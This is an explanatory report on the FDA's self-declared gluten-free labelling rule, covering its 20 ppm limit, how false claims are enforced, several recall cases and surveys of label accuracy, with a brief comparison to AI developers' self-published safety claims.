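# Self-Declared Safety Labels Without Required Testing: The FDA Gluten-Free Rule and AI Developers' Safety Claims

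## What does a gluten-free label promise, and who vouches for it?

In the United States, food makers choose whether to label a product "gluten-free", but a product with that label must meet a legal definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates most packaged food, wrote the definition in 2013. Nobody has to test the food first, and FDA does not approve the label before the product goes on sale. The maker vouches for the claim, which is called self-declaration. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers do something similar when they publish statements about how dangerous a model is and how they tested it.

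### Celiac disease

People with celiac disease, a chronic inflammatory disorder of the small intestine, depend most on the label. Gluten is a group of storage proteins in wheat, rye, barley and their crossbreeds. In people with the disease, it provokes an abnormal immune response that damages the villi, the finger-like projections through which the gut absorbs nutrients, according to FDA's *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Foods* (2013), the final rule that defined the gluten-free claim. Doctors associate the disease with anaemia, osteoporosis and infertility, and patients who do not manage it have a higher risk of intestinal cancer. There is no cure, but a strict gluten-free diet can clear the symptoms and may reverse the damage. FDA's *Labeling and Preventing Cross-Contact of Gluten for Packaged Foods; Request for Information* (2026) estimates that about 2 million Americans have the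 disease.

Patients cannot see a few milligrams of gluten in a kilogram of food. The ingredient list helps, but it is incomplete. Federal law requires manufacturers to name wheat because it counts as a major allergen, but rye and barley do not, so barley can be listed only as "malt extract". The list also omits accidental contamination, such as wheat that gets into oats and lentils from a shared silo, truck or production line. Patients cannot rely on feeling ill afterwards either, because a large share of them have no symptoms, including some with damaged villi.

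Before the rule, shoppers read long ingredient lists and telephoned manufacturers. One consumer group told FDA that some people on a gluten-free diet spent an extra 30 minutes a week shopping and that others had doubled their shopping time. Even with the rule in place, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in January 2026 that people with celiac disease or gluten sensitivities are "often forced to guess about their food options" (The Washington Times, 2026).

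### The definition

In the Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004, Congress directed the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, to define "gluten-free" and permit its use on labels. FDA proposed a definition in 2007, issued the final rule in August 2013 and gave manufacturers a year to comply. The rule is codified at 21 CFR 101.91.

Selling food under a false or misleading label was already illegal. The trouble was that "gluten-free" had no fixed meaning, so a product with the claim might contain 10 parts per million (ppm) of gluten or 100. The rule supplied the meaning, in four conditions:

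1. No ingredient may be a gluten-containing grain. That covers wheat (including spelt and kamut, which are species of wheat), rye, barley and crossbreeds such as triticale.
2. No ingredient may come from one of those grains unless the producer has processed it to remove gluten. Wheat flour fails here, while wheat starch can pass.
3. An ingredient that has gone through such processing must not bring the finished food to 20 ppm of gluten or more.
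4. Any gluten that gets in unavoidably, for example through contact with wheat during harvest or manufacture, must also stay below 20 ppm.

Oats and foods that never contained gluten, such as raw carrots or bottled water, may also carry the claim if they meet the last condition. Several foreign standards class oats with the gluten grains, but FDA chose not to, reasoning that very few celiac patients react to moderate amounts of uncontaminated oats. "No gluten", "free of gluten" and "without gluten" have the same legal meaning as "gluten-free".

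The conditions on ingredients apply whatever the laboratory finds, which produces some results that a reader who knows only the number would not expect:

| Food | Gluten in the finished food | May the maker call it gluten-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies with a little wheat flour in the recipe | 5 ppm | No |
| Soup thickened with wheat starch | 5 ppm | Yes, with a note that processing made the wheat acceptable |
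| Oats that touched wheat in a silo | 5 ppm | Yes |
| Oats that touched more wheat in a silo | 25 ppm | No |

The cookies fail because the baker deliberately added wheat flour, even though they contain no more gluten than the soup. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Gluten-Free Food Labeling Final Rule* gives two reasons for this strictness. The agency wants food makers to aim for as little gluten as possible, and it doesn't want shoppers to be confused by seeing wheat flour in the ingredients of a gluten-free food.

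*Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Foods* (2007), the proposed version of the rule, also gives a more practical reason, which is that FDA set no ppm limit for unprocessed grain ingredients because it would not need to test for them. If a loaf labelled gluten-free lists spelt flour among its ingredients, the loaf is misbranded, the legal term for food with a false or misleading label, and an official can establish that by reading the package. Contamination from a shared silo doesn't appear on an ingredient list, so someone has to test for it.

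### Where 20 ppm comes from

Twenty ppm is 20 milligrams of gluten per kilogram of food, or 0.002 percent. An ounce of food at that concentration contains 0.567 milligrams. The limit applies to concentration, not the total amount a person eats, so someone who eats half a kilogram of bread and pasta just under the limit takes in almost 10 milligrams.

FDA did not derive its gluten threshold from a safe dose. An FDA working group had identified four possible ways to set a threshold. One was to borrow an exemption from an existing statute, but no suitable statute existed. Another was a full risk assessment, which would estimate how much harm each level of exposure causes, but the clinical data were too limited. The remaining two were a safety assessment, which looks for a dose low enough to protect patients, and the limit of what laboratories could reliably measure.

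FDA scientists based the safety assessment on studies in which celiac patients ate known amounts of gluten. They divided the tolerable dose by uncertainty factors, including a factor of ten for differences between people, and converted the result into a concentration for someone who eats a lot of grain-based food. That concentration was between 0.01 and 0.06 ppm, at least 300 times lower than the limit FDA adopted.

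The agency judged that estimate to be conservative and highly uncertain, and declined to use it. No validated method could detect gluten at such low levels. FDA had in mind a form of ELISA, a laboratory test that uses antibodies to measure a protein. Scientists had shown that such tests worked reliably across many kinds of food only down to 20 ppm. FDA also agreed with commenters that manufacturers could not consistently stay below even 1 ppm. Many would have dropped the gluten-free claim, leaving patients with fewer and more expensive foods and a diet that was harder to follow.

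This is a decent argument that 20 ppm is a workable limit, but a weaker one that it is safe. FDA relied on the experience of some celiac researchers and on epidemiological evidence that most patients tolerate trace amounts, and it found no evidence that gluten below 20 ppm harms the large majority of them. But it acknowledged that the most sensitive patients might not be fully protected, and that nobody could yet define a clear threshold. A patient who takes "gluten-free" to mean "contains no gluten" or "safe for every celiac patient" is assuming more than the maker has promised.

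The 20 ppm limit is based on what tests can measure, and in 2007 one test manufacturer was already seeking validation at 5 ppm. FDA said in 2013 that better tests alone would not lead it to lower the limit, and that it would also want clinical evidence that 20 ppm does not protect patients enough. The limit has not changed, and patient groups have not pressed to lower it. According to the Celiac Disease Foundation's *Advocating for Clearer Labeling of Gluten in the U.S* (2026), the foundation and eight partner organisations asked FDA this year to keep it.

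### Why FDA requires no test

A maker may print the claim without testing either the ingredients or the finished food. It remains responsible for the truth of the claim all the same, and FDA checks through inspections and sampling once the food is on the market. The agency suggests four kinds of quality control, all optional:

- testing ingredients or finished foods in-house;
- hiring an outside laboratory to do the testing;
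- asking ingredient suppliers for certificates of gluten analysis;
- joining a third-party gluten-free certification programme.

The rule does not require testing, but FDA must have expected many firms to test anyway. In 2013 it estimated that full compliance would cost about $7 million a year, including $5.8 million for testing and $1 million for relabelling. Without testing, it is hard to see how a bakery that also handles wheat could know that it was under the limit. FDA also estimated that the rule would bring $110 million a year in health gains for people with celiac disease, assuming that makers comply in full.

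The preamble to the final rule, in which FDA answered public comments, is more specific about manufacturers that buy ingredients such as wheat starch. FDA "would expect" them, as good manufacturing practice, either to test the ingredient or to rely on a supplier's certificate and verify that the certificate is reliable. It would expect the supplier to qualify through an initial test and retests at least once a year. The text of the regulation includes none of these expectations.

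Many commenters asked FDA to require that someone certify or verify each food as below 20 ppm before the maker could label it gluten-free. FDA declined. It replied that makers already had a statutory duty to keep their labels truthful, and that foods and factories vary so much that prescribing one way to verify them all would be impractical and a poor use of the agency's resources. Manufacturers could choose the method that suited them.

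Another commenter proposed that makers print the actual gluten content on the package. FDA objected that the content changes whenever a maker switches supplier or recipe, so the proposal would in effect force makers to test each batch and reprint labels for slight variations. Also, no validated method could give an exact figure below 20 ppm. Others asked for factories or production lines that handle only gluten-free food. FDA thought this would be too expensive for many firms and that partitions, airflow control and cleaning between runs could keep gluten out.

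Most of these replies rest on the fact that the label is voluntary. The 2004 law required FDA to "permit" the claim, which FDA took to mean that it could not make anyone use it. A maker that finds the conditions too costly can drop the label and keep selling the same food. The patient then loses a usable product, or at least a way to recognise one, and the food is no safer.

That constraint is a strong reason not to require testing of every batch, but a much weaker reason not to require, say, one test a year by any scientifically valid method. An annual test would need no new labels and would be close to what FDA already expected of firms that use wheat starch. In its published replies, FDA addressed the more demanding proposals but did not discuss this one separately. It moved somewhat in this direction in 2020, when it began to require records from makers of fermented and hydrolysed foods,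 for which no reliable gluten test exists.

### Three ways to vouch for a claim

Self-declaration is one of several options for a regulator. In third-party certification, an organisation other than the maker or the government checks the product or process and licenses a mark. Under government approval, a government agency reviews the evidence before the product may go on sale, as FDA does with new drugs.

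Every gluten-free claim is the manufacturer's own declaration, and some manufacturers also pay for private certification. Certifiers may hold them to a stricter limit than FDA does, such as 5 or 10 ppm, but the manufacturer remains legally responsible for the claim. FDA does not endorse, accredit or recommend any certifier, and asks only that a manufacturer's use of the logo be truthful and not misleading. A shopper who trusts a seal is therefore trusting a private organisation's standards, and has to find out what they are.

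US food law also allows a looser form of self-declaration, in which companies may decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA lays out plan to close ingredients ‘loophole’ targeted by RFK Jr*, reported that FDA had proposed in August to make companies provide more information about the chemicals they clear in this way. Anyone with a laboratory can check a gluten-free claim by testing the food against the 20 ppm limit, but a company's conclusion that a chemical is safe is a judgement, and an outsider who wants to dispute it needs to see the evidence.

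Efforts to change gluten labelling have so far focused on disclosure. In 2023 the advocacy group Celiac Journey petitioned FDA to require makers to name every gluten source in the ingredient list and to control cross-contact. In January 2026 FDA asked the public for evidence, which it intends to use in deciding what to regulate next. By September, there were three bills in Congress on required gluten labelling beyond wheat (Mondello, 2026, *With 3 Federal Bills in Play, Hopes are High for Full Gluten*).

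### What AI developers publish

AI developers make their safety claims mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and how it will respond at each level of risk. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. Someone who reads in a system card that a model gives little useful help to a would-be weapon maker is in much the same position as the patient holding a box of crackers. Neither can tell from ordinary use whether the claim is true, and in both cases the company that wrote the claim also sells the product. California has begun to regulate some of these statements through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Regulating them raises the same choice FDA faced in 2013,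 whether to accept the maker's word and punish false claims later or to have someone else check first.

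## How are false gluten-free claims caught, and what follows?

According to FDA's answers on the rule, once a gluten-free food is on sale, the agency samples food and inspects factories on its own initiative. It also reviews labels and follows up on complaints from consumers and industry.

FDA began one round of unprompted sampling in July 2015, less than a year after manufacturers had to comply with the rule. By August 2016 it had tested 702 samples of cereals, grain bars and flours labelled gluten-free, according to FDA's *Gluten-Free Food Product Surveillance Sampling*. Five samples, all from one product source, were over the limit. The manufacturer recalled the food, looked for the root cause and changed its process, and FDA found no violation when it sampled again.

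Reading labels is cheaper than testing food and catches a different kind of mistake. *Gluten-Free Food Labeling* (McKinnon, D'lima and Ma, 2022), a presentation by three FDA officials, describes two hypothetical examples based on real cases. In one, a manufacturer used a seasoning mix that contained wheat and never reviewed its own label. In the other, a manufacturer used soy sauce brewed from wheat because it had misunderstood the rule on fermented ingredients. Both companies recalled their products. The first then took the wheat out of the seasoning, and the second took the gluten-free claim off the label.

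### From a complaint to a recall

Anyone can report a product to FDA, including a doctor or a rival manufacturer. The agency asks for the lot number, the place and date of purchase, and photographs of the label. If someone has fallen ill, it also asks about symptoms and any history of celiac disease. The lot number matters because contamination may affect only a few days' production.

If the ingredient list doesn't show whether a gluten-free claim is false, FDA can test the food. It uses two sandwich ELISA kits in tandem. In each kit, one antibody holds the gluten to a plate, and a second attaches to the gluten and triggers a colour change whose strength indicates how much gluten is present. A food labelled gluten-free is misbranded under section 403(a)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if it tests at 20 ppm or more or contains a forbidden ingredient.

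FDA then decides case by case what to do. It may send a warning letter, which lists the violations and gives the company 15 working days to explain how it will correct them. The letter imposes no fine. The company may recall the food, change the recipe or correct the label whether or not it has received a letter.

Popsalot, a popcorn company in Paramount, California, went through most of these steps. FDA inspected the company in March 2016 and found more than 20 ppm of gluten in its Moroccan Mystique flavour. Food Safety News' *FDA warning letters* reported that the agency also objected to the company's website, which was mentioned on the package and described every Popsalot recipe as gluten-free. The recall dates come from AI Analytics' *FDA recall F-2285-2016*, a copy of the agency's record. The last date comes from FDA's *POPSALOT, LLC* (2020), the letter that closed the case.

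| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–23 March 2016 | FDA inspects Popsalot |
| 5 May 2016 | Popsalot begins a voluntary recall in California |
| 21 June 2016 | FDA sends the warning letter |
| 27 October 2016 | The recall ends |
| 30 April 2020 | FDA tells Popsalot that it appears to have addressed the violations |

The recall began almost seven weeks before the warning letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. For patients, the important delay was the six weeks between the end of the inspection and the start of the recall. The nearly four years FDA took to close the file mattered less to them, because the recalled popcorn was long gone by then.

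### The Cheerios recall

On 5 October 2015, General Mills announced a recall of 1.8 million boxes of gluten-free Cheerios. It had only recently introduced the cereal, which it makes mainly from oats, when its plant in Lodi, California, lost rail service that July. Workers had to move gluten-free oat flour from rail cars to trucks for delivery to the plant. During this period wheat flour got into the oat flour system, in what the company called an isolated incident. Athavaley and Iyer (2015) reported the company's account for Reuters the day after the announcement, in *General Mills recalls 1.8 million boxes of gluten-free Cheerios*.

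By then FDA had received at least 125 complaints from people who reported stomach and bowel trouble from September onwards, according to Food Safety News' *FDA: Gastrointestinal Problems Reported From Eating Recalled Cheerios* (2015). Allergic Living's *‘Gluten-free’ Cheerios Recalled Due to Wheat Contamination* (2015) noted that the agency had opened an inquiry in September, before the recall. It tested 36 samples from different plants and lots. Most met the gluten-free definition, but one sample of Honey Nut Cheerios contained 43 ppm of gluten, FDA said in a statement reproduced in Celiac Disease Foundation's *What is the problem and what is being done about it?* (2015). The recall covered 13 lots of Honey Nut and four of the original cereal.

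Complaints worked in this case, though slowly, since the cereal dated from July. They were unusually likely to work because Cheerios sell in such large numbers that even a few days' bad production reached enough people for a pattern to appear. A bakery that sells a few hundred loaves a week will not generate 125 reports. Complaints can also miss contamination because an upset stomach has many possible causes and celiac patients without symptoms have nothing to report.

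### How an average can hide a bad box

The case also revived a dispute between General Mills and Gluten Free Watchdog over how the company tested its cereal. Gluten Free Watchdog, run by the dietitian Tricia Thompson, commissions gluten tests of food on sale. According to the group's *Gluten-Related Disorder?*, General Mills staff pulled 12 to 18 boxes in each 24-hour production cycle and ground up the contents of each. They mixed a portion from every box into one composite, ground it again, tested 12 sub-samples of it and averaged the results.

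Suppose that staff pull 12 boxes, of which 11 contain 5 ppm of gluten and one contains 150 ppm. The average is:

(11 × 5 + 150) ÷ 12 = 17.1 ppm

The lot passes, although one box is at more than seven times the limit. A 30-gram bowl from that box contains 4.5 milligrams of gluten, while a bowl from any of the others contains 0.15 milligrams. If the other 11 boxes had no gluten, the average would stay below 20 ppm until the bad box reached 240 ppm. Sampling 18 boxes instead of 12 would raise that threshold to 360 ppm, because more clean cereal would dilute the bad box.

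Mixing the portions makes the bad box even harder to find. If the laboratory blended them perfectly, every sub-sample would measure about 17 ppm and nobody would detect the box at 150 ppm. In practice the blend may be uneven. Thompson saw results from a trial lot that General Mills did not sell as gluten-free. One sub-sample was above 90 ppm, while the average was between 10 and 13 ppm. With 12 sub-samples, the other 11 must have averaged about 6 ppm or less.

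That result could come from a stray fleck of barley in one sub-sample, in which case the lot might be fine, or from a badly contaminated box. Thompson wanted the company to test the individual boxes whenever any reading reached 20 ppm, which would distinguish the two cases. General Mills replied that it also looked at the confidence interval around the average, the range that probably contains the lot's true average. This is better than looking at the average alone, because one very high reading widens the interval. But the interval still describes the whole lot rather than the individual box a patient buys. FDA compared its 43 ppm sample directly with the limit instead of averaging it with the 35 others.

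General Mills had not tested any finished cereal from the recalled production days, according to a company letter that Gluten Free Watchdog posted, so averaging had nothing to do with the recalled boxes. The company broke the law by selling misbranded food, not by skipping the tests, which FDA does not require. But testing was its best chance of finding the problem before the boxes left the plant.

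### A supplier's certified flour

On 18 September 2026 GF Blends recalled flour and baking mixes sold under the brands Truly AIP and EAT G.A.N.G.S.T.E.R. The company had used plantain flour from a supplier, PMF Global, that was labelled as certified gluten-free. Plantain naturally contains no gluten, so any gluten had to come from contamination. Independent tests found gluten in the flour, and all the recalled products were well over 20 ppm, according to the company's announcement on FDA's website, *GF Blends Recalls Truly AIP All Purpose Flour and Bread Mix* (2026).

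Complaints did not reveal the problem. As of 17 September, GF Blends had received no reports of illness, even though the products had been sold nationwide through Amazon and the brands' own websites. The lot numbers look like production dates. If they are, the affected lots were made between late February and early August, and people may have been eating the mixes for months.

Buying from a certified supplier is a sensible precaution, and close to the quality controls FDA suggests, but in this case it passed one supplier's mistake to several products. Someone had to test the flour again to find the mistake, and GF Blends did not say who ordered those tests.

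An entry dated 4 November in Recall Atlas' *GF Blends Inc recalls Gluten Free Truly AIP Rustic Bread Mix* (2026) probably reflects FDA's classification and publication of the September recall, not a second recall. It covers a Truly AIP bread mix in the same 14-ounce size and gives the same reason, undeclared wheat gluten. Such gaps are normal. Popsalot began its recall in May 2016, and FDA's report on it is dated late September. The November entry puts the bread mix in Class I, the most serious of FDA's three recall classes, for food with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Popsalot's popcorn was in Class II, where serious harm is unlikely or the effects are temporary.

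### What the law lets FDA do

GF Blends appears to have believed its supplier, but a label can be false even if the company believes it, and that belief doesn't necessarily protect the company from prosecution. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 332. Injunction proceedings* and the penalty section that follows it, anyone who commits a prohibited act, such as shipping misbranded food across state lines, faces up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Prosecutors need not prove intent. The maximum rises to three years and $10,000 if they do prove an intent to defraud or mislead, or if the defendant has a previous conviction under the Act. The general federal statute on fines now allows much higher amounts.

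A shop that resells misbranded crackers in good faith can escape the lesser penalty if it holds a signed guarantee from its US supplier that the crackers were lawful. The supplier is then responsible for the guarantee.

FDA can also go to court over the food itself. A judge may issue an injunction against further violations or order misbranded food seized. The owner may then get the seized food back under bond to correct it. While FDA prepares such a case, it can detain the food for 20 days, or 30 if necessary, if an official has "reason to believe" that it is misbranded. These powers, in *§ 334. Seizure*, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, apply whichever grain the gluten came from. However, the government may normally bring only one seizure case at a time over the same alleged misbranding, unless it has already won a judgment on it or FDA has probable cause to think that the food is dangerous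 or the label fraudulent or harmfully misleading.

FDA's power to order a recall, which Congress created in 2011, is narrower than any of these. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs, § 350l* limits it to food that is either adulterated or misbranded under section 343(w), which covers undeclared major allergens. A false gluten-free claim falls under section 343(a)(1) (section 403(a)(1) of the Act). So FDA can't order a recall merely because the claim is false. It must show that the food also fits one of the two listed grounds, and that eating it would probably cause serious harm or death.

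Barley and rye, unlike wheat, are not on the list of major allergens, and Congress did not add them when it extended the list to sesame from 2023, a change that FDA records in its allergen guidance. The result is rather odd:

| Food labelled "gluten-free" | Can FDA order a recall on the allergen ground? |
|---|---|
| Contains wheat flour that the label does not declare | Yes, if serious harm is probable |
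| Lists wheat flour among its ingredients | No, because the label declares the allergen |
| Lists barley malt extract | No |
| Contains rye flour that the label does not declare | No |

All four foods are misbranded and could injure someone with celiac disease. FDA might argue that the barley or rye makes the food adulterated, since its *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018) counts a "deleterious substance" that may injure health as one form of adulteration. That argument would be weak for an ordinary grain that most people eat safely, though the statute doesn't expressly rule it out.

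Even where the recall power applies, FDA must first invite the company in writing to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution and must offer a hearing within two days. Only the FDA commissioner can then order the recall. A company that defies the order faces civil penalties of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. FDA cannot impose civil fines for ordinary misbranding, so it has few options between sending a warning letter and going to court.

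Companies often recall food that FDA could not force them to recall. In October 2022 the company behind Cedar Creek Popcorn recalled a caramel popcorn labelled "Gluten Free" whose package also declared wheat and barley, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall F-0142-2023*. FDA could not have ordered that recall on the ground of an undeclared allergen, because the label named the wheat. A company may still recall a product to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit.

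### Suits by consumers and competitors

Private parties cannot enforce the gluten-free rule directly, because the Act reserves enforcement to government. Consumers instead sue under state laws against deceptive practices and false advertising. They can argue that a label failed to meet the federal definition, but a state may not set a stricter one.

Competitors can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. In POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola (2014), the Supreme Court held that FDA's authority over food labels does not bar such suits. The case concerned a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3 percent pomegranate juice. A bakery that spends money to keep wheat out of its bread could bring the same kind of claim against a rival that falsely labels its bread gluten-free.

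These suits can produce damages, which FDA has no power to award. They work best when the evidence is printed on the package, as when the ingredient list includes barley malt. Contamination is harder to prove, because a consumer who falls ill has usually eaten much of the food and may not have kept the box with its lot number. Proving that a product is regularly over the limit requires buying several lots and paying a laboratory to test them.

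### Gluten Free Watchdog's complaints about FDA

Gluten Free Watchdog checks gluten-free claims outside the courts. It pays a private laboratory, Bia Diagnostics, to test products with a sandwich ELISA (Gluten Free Watchdog, 2025). It also collects labels and sends complaints to FDA and manufacturers.

Many of those complaints require no laboratory testing because the product's own ingredient list contradicts its gluten-free label. The group and the lawyer Kaki Schmidt coined the term "facial misbranding" for such cases. *Timely Topics in Gluten-Free Labeling* (2019) gives malt extract and malt syrup as typical examples. Gluten Free Watchdog's *A Bit of Good News from the FDA on Gluten-Free Labeling Issues* reports that in August 2018 Thompson told FDA about two cases she had dealt with in a single day, a sauce made with barley beer and a cookie made with spelt.

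FDA has confirmed that foods labeled gluten-free may not contain malt extract or soy sauce brewed from wheat, but Gluten Free Watchdog wants more enforcement and has filed a formal petition asking for it. According to the group's *Lack of FDA enforcement action against manufacturers labeling products gluten-free*, five other celiac organisations joined it in asking whether FDA intended to take action over barley malt.

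On 1 October 2024, FDA moved food complaints to a new central system, promising more consistent processing. Fifteen months later, Gluten Free Watchdog searched FDA's published recalls, safety alerts and enforcement reports for the products it had reported since the move. It found no public action against any of the manufacturers, according to its *Is the FDA enforcing the gluten-free labeling rule*.

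That search can't rule out private pressure from FDA. The agency posts warning letters on a separate page, and a company that quietly changes its recipe after a call from the agency may never appear in any of these lists. The complaint is still strong, because the group's published examples are products that list barley as an ingredient. If violations printed on the package take more than a year to produce a visible result, contamination that requires sampling and laboratory work is unlikely to produce one sooner.

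Recent FDA warning letters suggest that the agency is also slow to act on problems unrelated to gluten. FDA's *Eniva USA, Inc* (2025) was sent to a supplement maker in September 2025, after an inspection that ended in January. The interval was about ten months in FDA's *Hearthy Foods, Inc* (2026) and more than six in FDA's *Flax & More Corporation* (2026), compared with three for Popsalot's letter. A handful of letters can't establish a trend, and some of the delay is deliberate. Food Safety News' *Popcorn Daddy Popcorn warned by FDA over unsanitary conditions in manufacturing facility* (2023) reports that FDA often gives a company months or years to correct a problem before issuing a warning.

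The number of food facilities must also limit what FDA can do. In 2022 McKinnon and colleagues counted more than 93,000 registered food facilities in the United States and 124,000 abroad, and gluten is only one of the things inspectors look for. A cereal or cookie can sell out well before FDA writes to its maker. Gluten Free Watchdog's *FDA thinks gluten-free means what is says* advises people with celiac disease to keep reading ingredient lists, even on food labelled gluten-free.

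## How often are gluten-free labels wrong?

Slow enforcement does less harm if few labels are false. The main US evidence is FDA's sampling from July 2015 to August 2016, in which five of 702 samples were over the limit. The samples came from more than 250 cereals, grain bars and flours, and all five failures came from one product, according to National Law Review's *More Than 99.5% of ‘Gluten-Free’ Products Tested by FDA in Compliance* (2017).

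### One failure in 250 products

FDA's compliance rate of above 99.5 percent is based on products, not samples. One of 250 products failed (0.4 percent), as did five of 702 samples (0.7 percent). Products are the better unit here because the five failing samples came from the same contaminated product and amount to one failure.

However, one failure in 250 products gives only a rough estimate of how often the labels are wrong. If FDA had drawn those products at random from all the labelled cereals, grain bars and flours on sale, the best estimate would be 1 in 250, but the true rate could be as high as 1 in 45. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.2 percent. If 2.2 percent of products were really over the limit, FDA would expect to find five or six in its sample, but about one time in 40 it would find one or none, which is the cut-off used to set the top of the interval.

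That interval accounts only for random sampling error, but FDA described its selection as a "wide variety" of foods, not a random sample. The three groups leave out bread, cookies, soups, spices and popcorn, so the survey would not have covered Popsalot's popcorn.

FDA took fewer than three samples per product on average, which is enough to detect a product that is always contaminated but could easily miss one that is contaminated occasionally. If one lot in 20 of a cereal is over the limit, samples from three different lots will all pass 86 percent of the time.

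The survey also checked only the 20 ppm limit, so a cereal made with barley malt would have counted as compliant if it tested at 5 ppm. *Timely Topics in Gluten-Free Labeling* suggests that some manufacturers wrongly believe the rule requires only a result below 20 ppm.

### Other tests of American food

Tricia Thompson of Gluten Free Watchdog and Suzanne Simpson of Columbia University's celiac centre found a much higher failure rate. Their 2014 paper, *A comparison of gluten levels in labeled gluten-free and certified gluten-free foods*, reported on 158 products bought between April 2011 and April 2014. A laboratory tested each one in duplicate with a sandwich ELISA, and eight (5.1 percent) contained at least 20 ppm of gluten. The data came from Gluten Free Watchdog's subscription testing service, and the products were either easy to buy or ones somebody had asked the group to test. People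 probably ask for tests of foods they already suspect, which would push the failure rate up.

The choice of foods may also explain part of the gap with FDA's results. The eight failures were a hot drink, a bread product, breadcrumbs, a crispbread, a cookie, a hot cereal, a spice and a tortilla. Only the hot cereal clearly belongs to one of FDA's three groups.

Sharma, Pereira and Williams found a rate closer to FDA's in a market survey published in *Food Chemistry*. BakeryandSnacks' *FDA survey shows excellent compliance for gluten-free labeled foods* reports that 1.1 percent of their labelled foods were over the limit. Foods without the label did much worse, and 19 contained more than 100 ppm, including 14 breakfast cereals.

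Lee, Anderson and Ryu's *Gluten contamination in foods labeled as "gluten free" in the United States* is the outlier, finding 16 of 78 samples (20.5 percent) at or above 20 ppm, including five of eight breakfast cereals. This figure is doubtful because the team used a competitive ELISA, a version of the test meant for foods such as beer and soy sauce, in which processing has broken the gluten into fragments. Gluten Free Watchdog points out in *Gluten Contamination in Labeled Gluten-Free Foods* that the foods in the study do not appear to be of that kind.

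| Survey | Labelled foods tested | Over the limit | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | More than 250 products | 0.4% | Only three food groups |
| Sharma and colleagues | 275 foods | 1.1% | Predates the compliance deadline |
| Thompson and Simpson | 158 products | 5.1% | Many products tested on request |
| Lee and colleagues | 78 samples | 20.5% | Unsuitable test |

A plausible range for American packaged food is therefore half a percent to five percent. The true figure may be a little higher for baked goods, because heat makes gluten harder to extract and measure. *Gluten Analysis and Regulation* (Popping, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026), a review of testing methods and law, covers trials in which many laboratories measure the same prepared food. In baked and high-fat foods, typical results were 20 to 40 percent too low. With a 40 percent error, a cookie with 30 ppm of gluten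 would test at 18 ppm and pass.

It is harder to say whether the rule itself made labels more accurate. Before it took effect, FDA estimated that 5 percent of labelled products would need new labels, 4.9 percent because of their gluten content and 0.1 percent because of a forbidden ingredient. Much of the difference between 4.9 percent and the later 0.4 percent may come from which foods each team tested, because Sharma and colleagues found a rate of only 1.1 percent in a survey they seem to have finished before the August 2014 deadline.

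### Certified and merely labelled foods

Shoppers who distrust a manufacturer's own gluten-free claim can look for a certifier's seal. In Thompson and Simpson's data, certified products failed only slightly less often than uncertified ones, at two of 46 (4.3 percent) versus six of 112 (5.4 percent). Because so few products were tested, the 95 percent interval for the certified failure rate runs from about 0.5 to 15 percent, and one more failure would have raised that rate above the uncertified one. Two other certified products contained between 10 and 20 ppm, which is legal but above the limits of all three main certifiers in the American market at the time.

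Certified products can still fail, partly because certifiers do not test every batch. Popping and colleagues describe the gluten-free standard of BRCGS, a large private certification scheme. The scheme certifies the factory's system for keeping gluten out, and even a good system can let through a lot with too much gluten. An auditor spends a day or a day and a half at the factory, or adds about half a day to a broader food safety audit. An accredited laboratory must run at least one verification test a year.

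A larger comparison, *Prevalence of Gluten Contamination in Certified and Non-Certified Foods Labelled "Gluten-Free"*, reported more than 20 ppm of gluten in 13 of 98 certified samples. It used the Nima sensor, a portable device that lets diners test their own food. *A Portable Gluten Sensor for Celiac Disease Patients* (Marić and Scherf, 2021) checked the sensor against a laboratory ELISA and concluded that the sensor may be unreliable, depending on the food and the user. The 13 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often certified labels are wrong.

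Italian data are slightly more favourable to certification. Verma, Gatti and colleagues (2017), in *Gluten Contamination in Naturally or Labeled Gluten-Free Products Marketed in Italy*, found that two of 93 labelled products contained more than 20 ppm of gluten, and neither had the Crossed Ear, a certification mark. Two failures are too few to show that certification prevented others, and companies that pay for a seal may already be more careful than their rivals.

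### Results from other countries

The largest survey is also from Italy. *Gluten quantification in gluten-free food for celiac people* (Pavoni, Bertasi and colleagues, 2022) tested 4,615 labelled specimens from two northern regions with an ELISA between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 28 (0.6 percent) contained at least 20 ppm of gluten. Nearly two-thirds of the specimens were pasta, so this rate is weaker evidence about bread or cookies.

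Results elsewhere are much worse:

- In China, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gluten Contamination of Labelled Gluten-Free Food Products Marketed in China*, used a sandwich ELISA on 119 packaged products and found gluten contamination in 13.4 percent.
- In Turkey, 16.7 percent of commercial gluten-free flours were over 20 ppm, according to *Naturally gluten-free flours are commonly contaminated*. Among all the oat, buckwheat, corn and rice flours in that study, the share was about half.
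- In Jordan, 47 of 182 products (25.8 percent) were over 20 ppm on a sandwich ELISA, and the worst contained 396 ppm, according to *Gluten contamination in commercially available gluten-free products in Jordan*.

Li and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the average contamination rate of labelled foods was 9.5 percent (interval 4.8 to 15.7 percent). Rates in Italy and Jordan are so far apart that this average is a poor guide to any one country. Researchers in all four countries used the same 20 ppm threshold or a test built around it, so the threshold cannot explain why Italian labels are more reliable. Differences in factories and official controls are more likely explanations. European Union law, for instance, treats barley and rye as allergens along with wheat, and requires food businesses to have procedures against allergen contamination.

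The ideal comparison would be between the United States and a country that makes companies test, and Argentina is the obvious candidate. Its food code requires a laboratory analysis before the authorities approve a gluten-free product. Popping and colleagues note that it also sets the limit at 10 ppm and requires an official symbol on the package. If compulsory testing makes a large difference, Argentine labels should be wrong less often than American ones.

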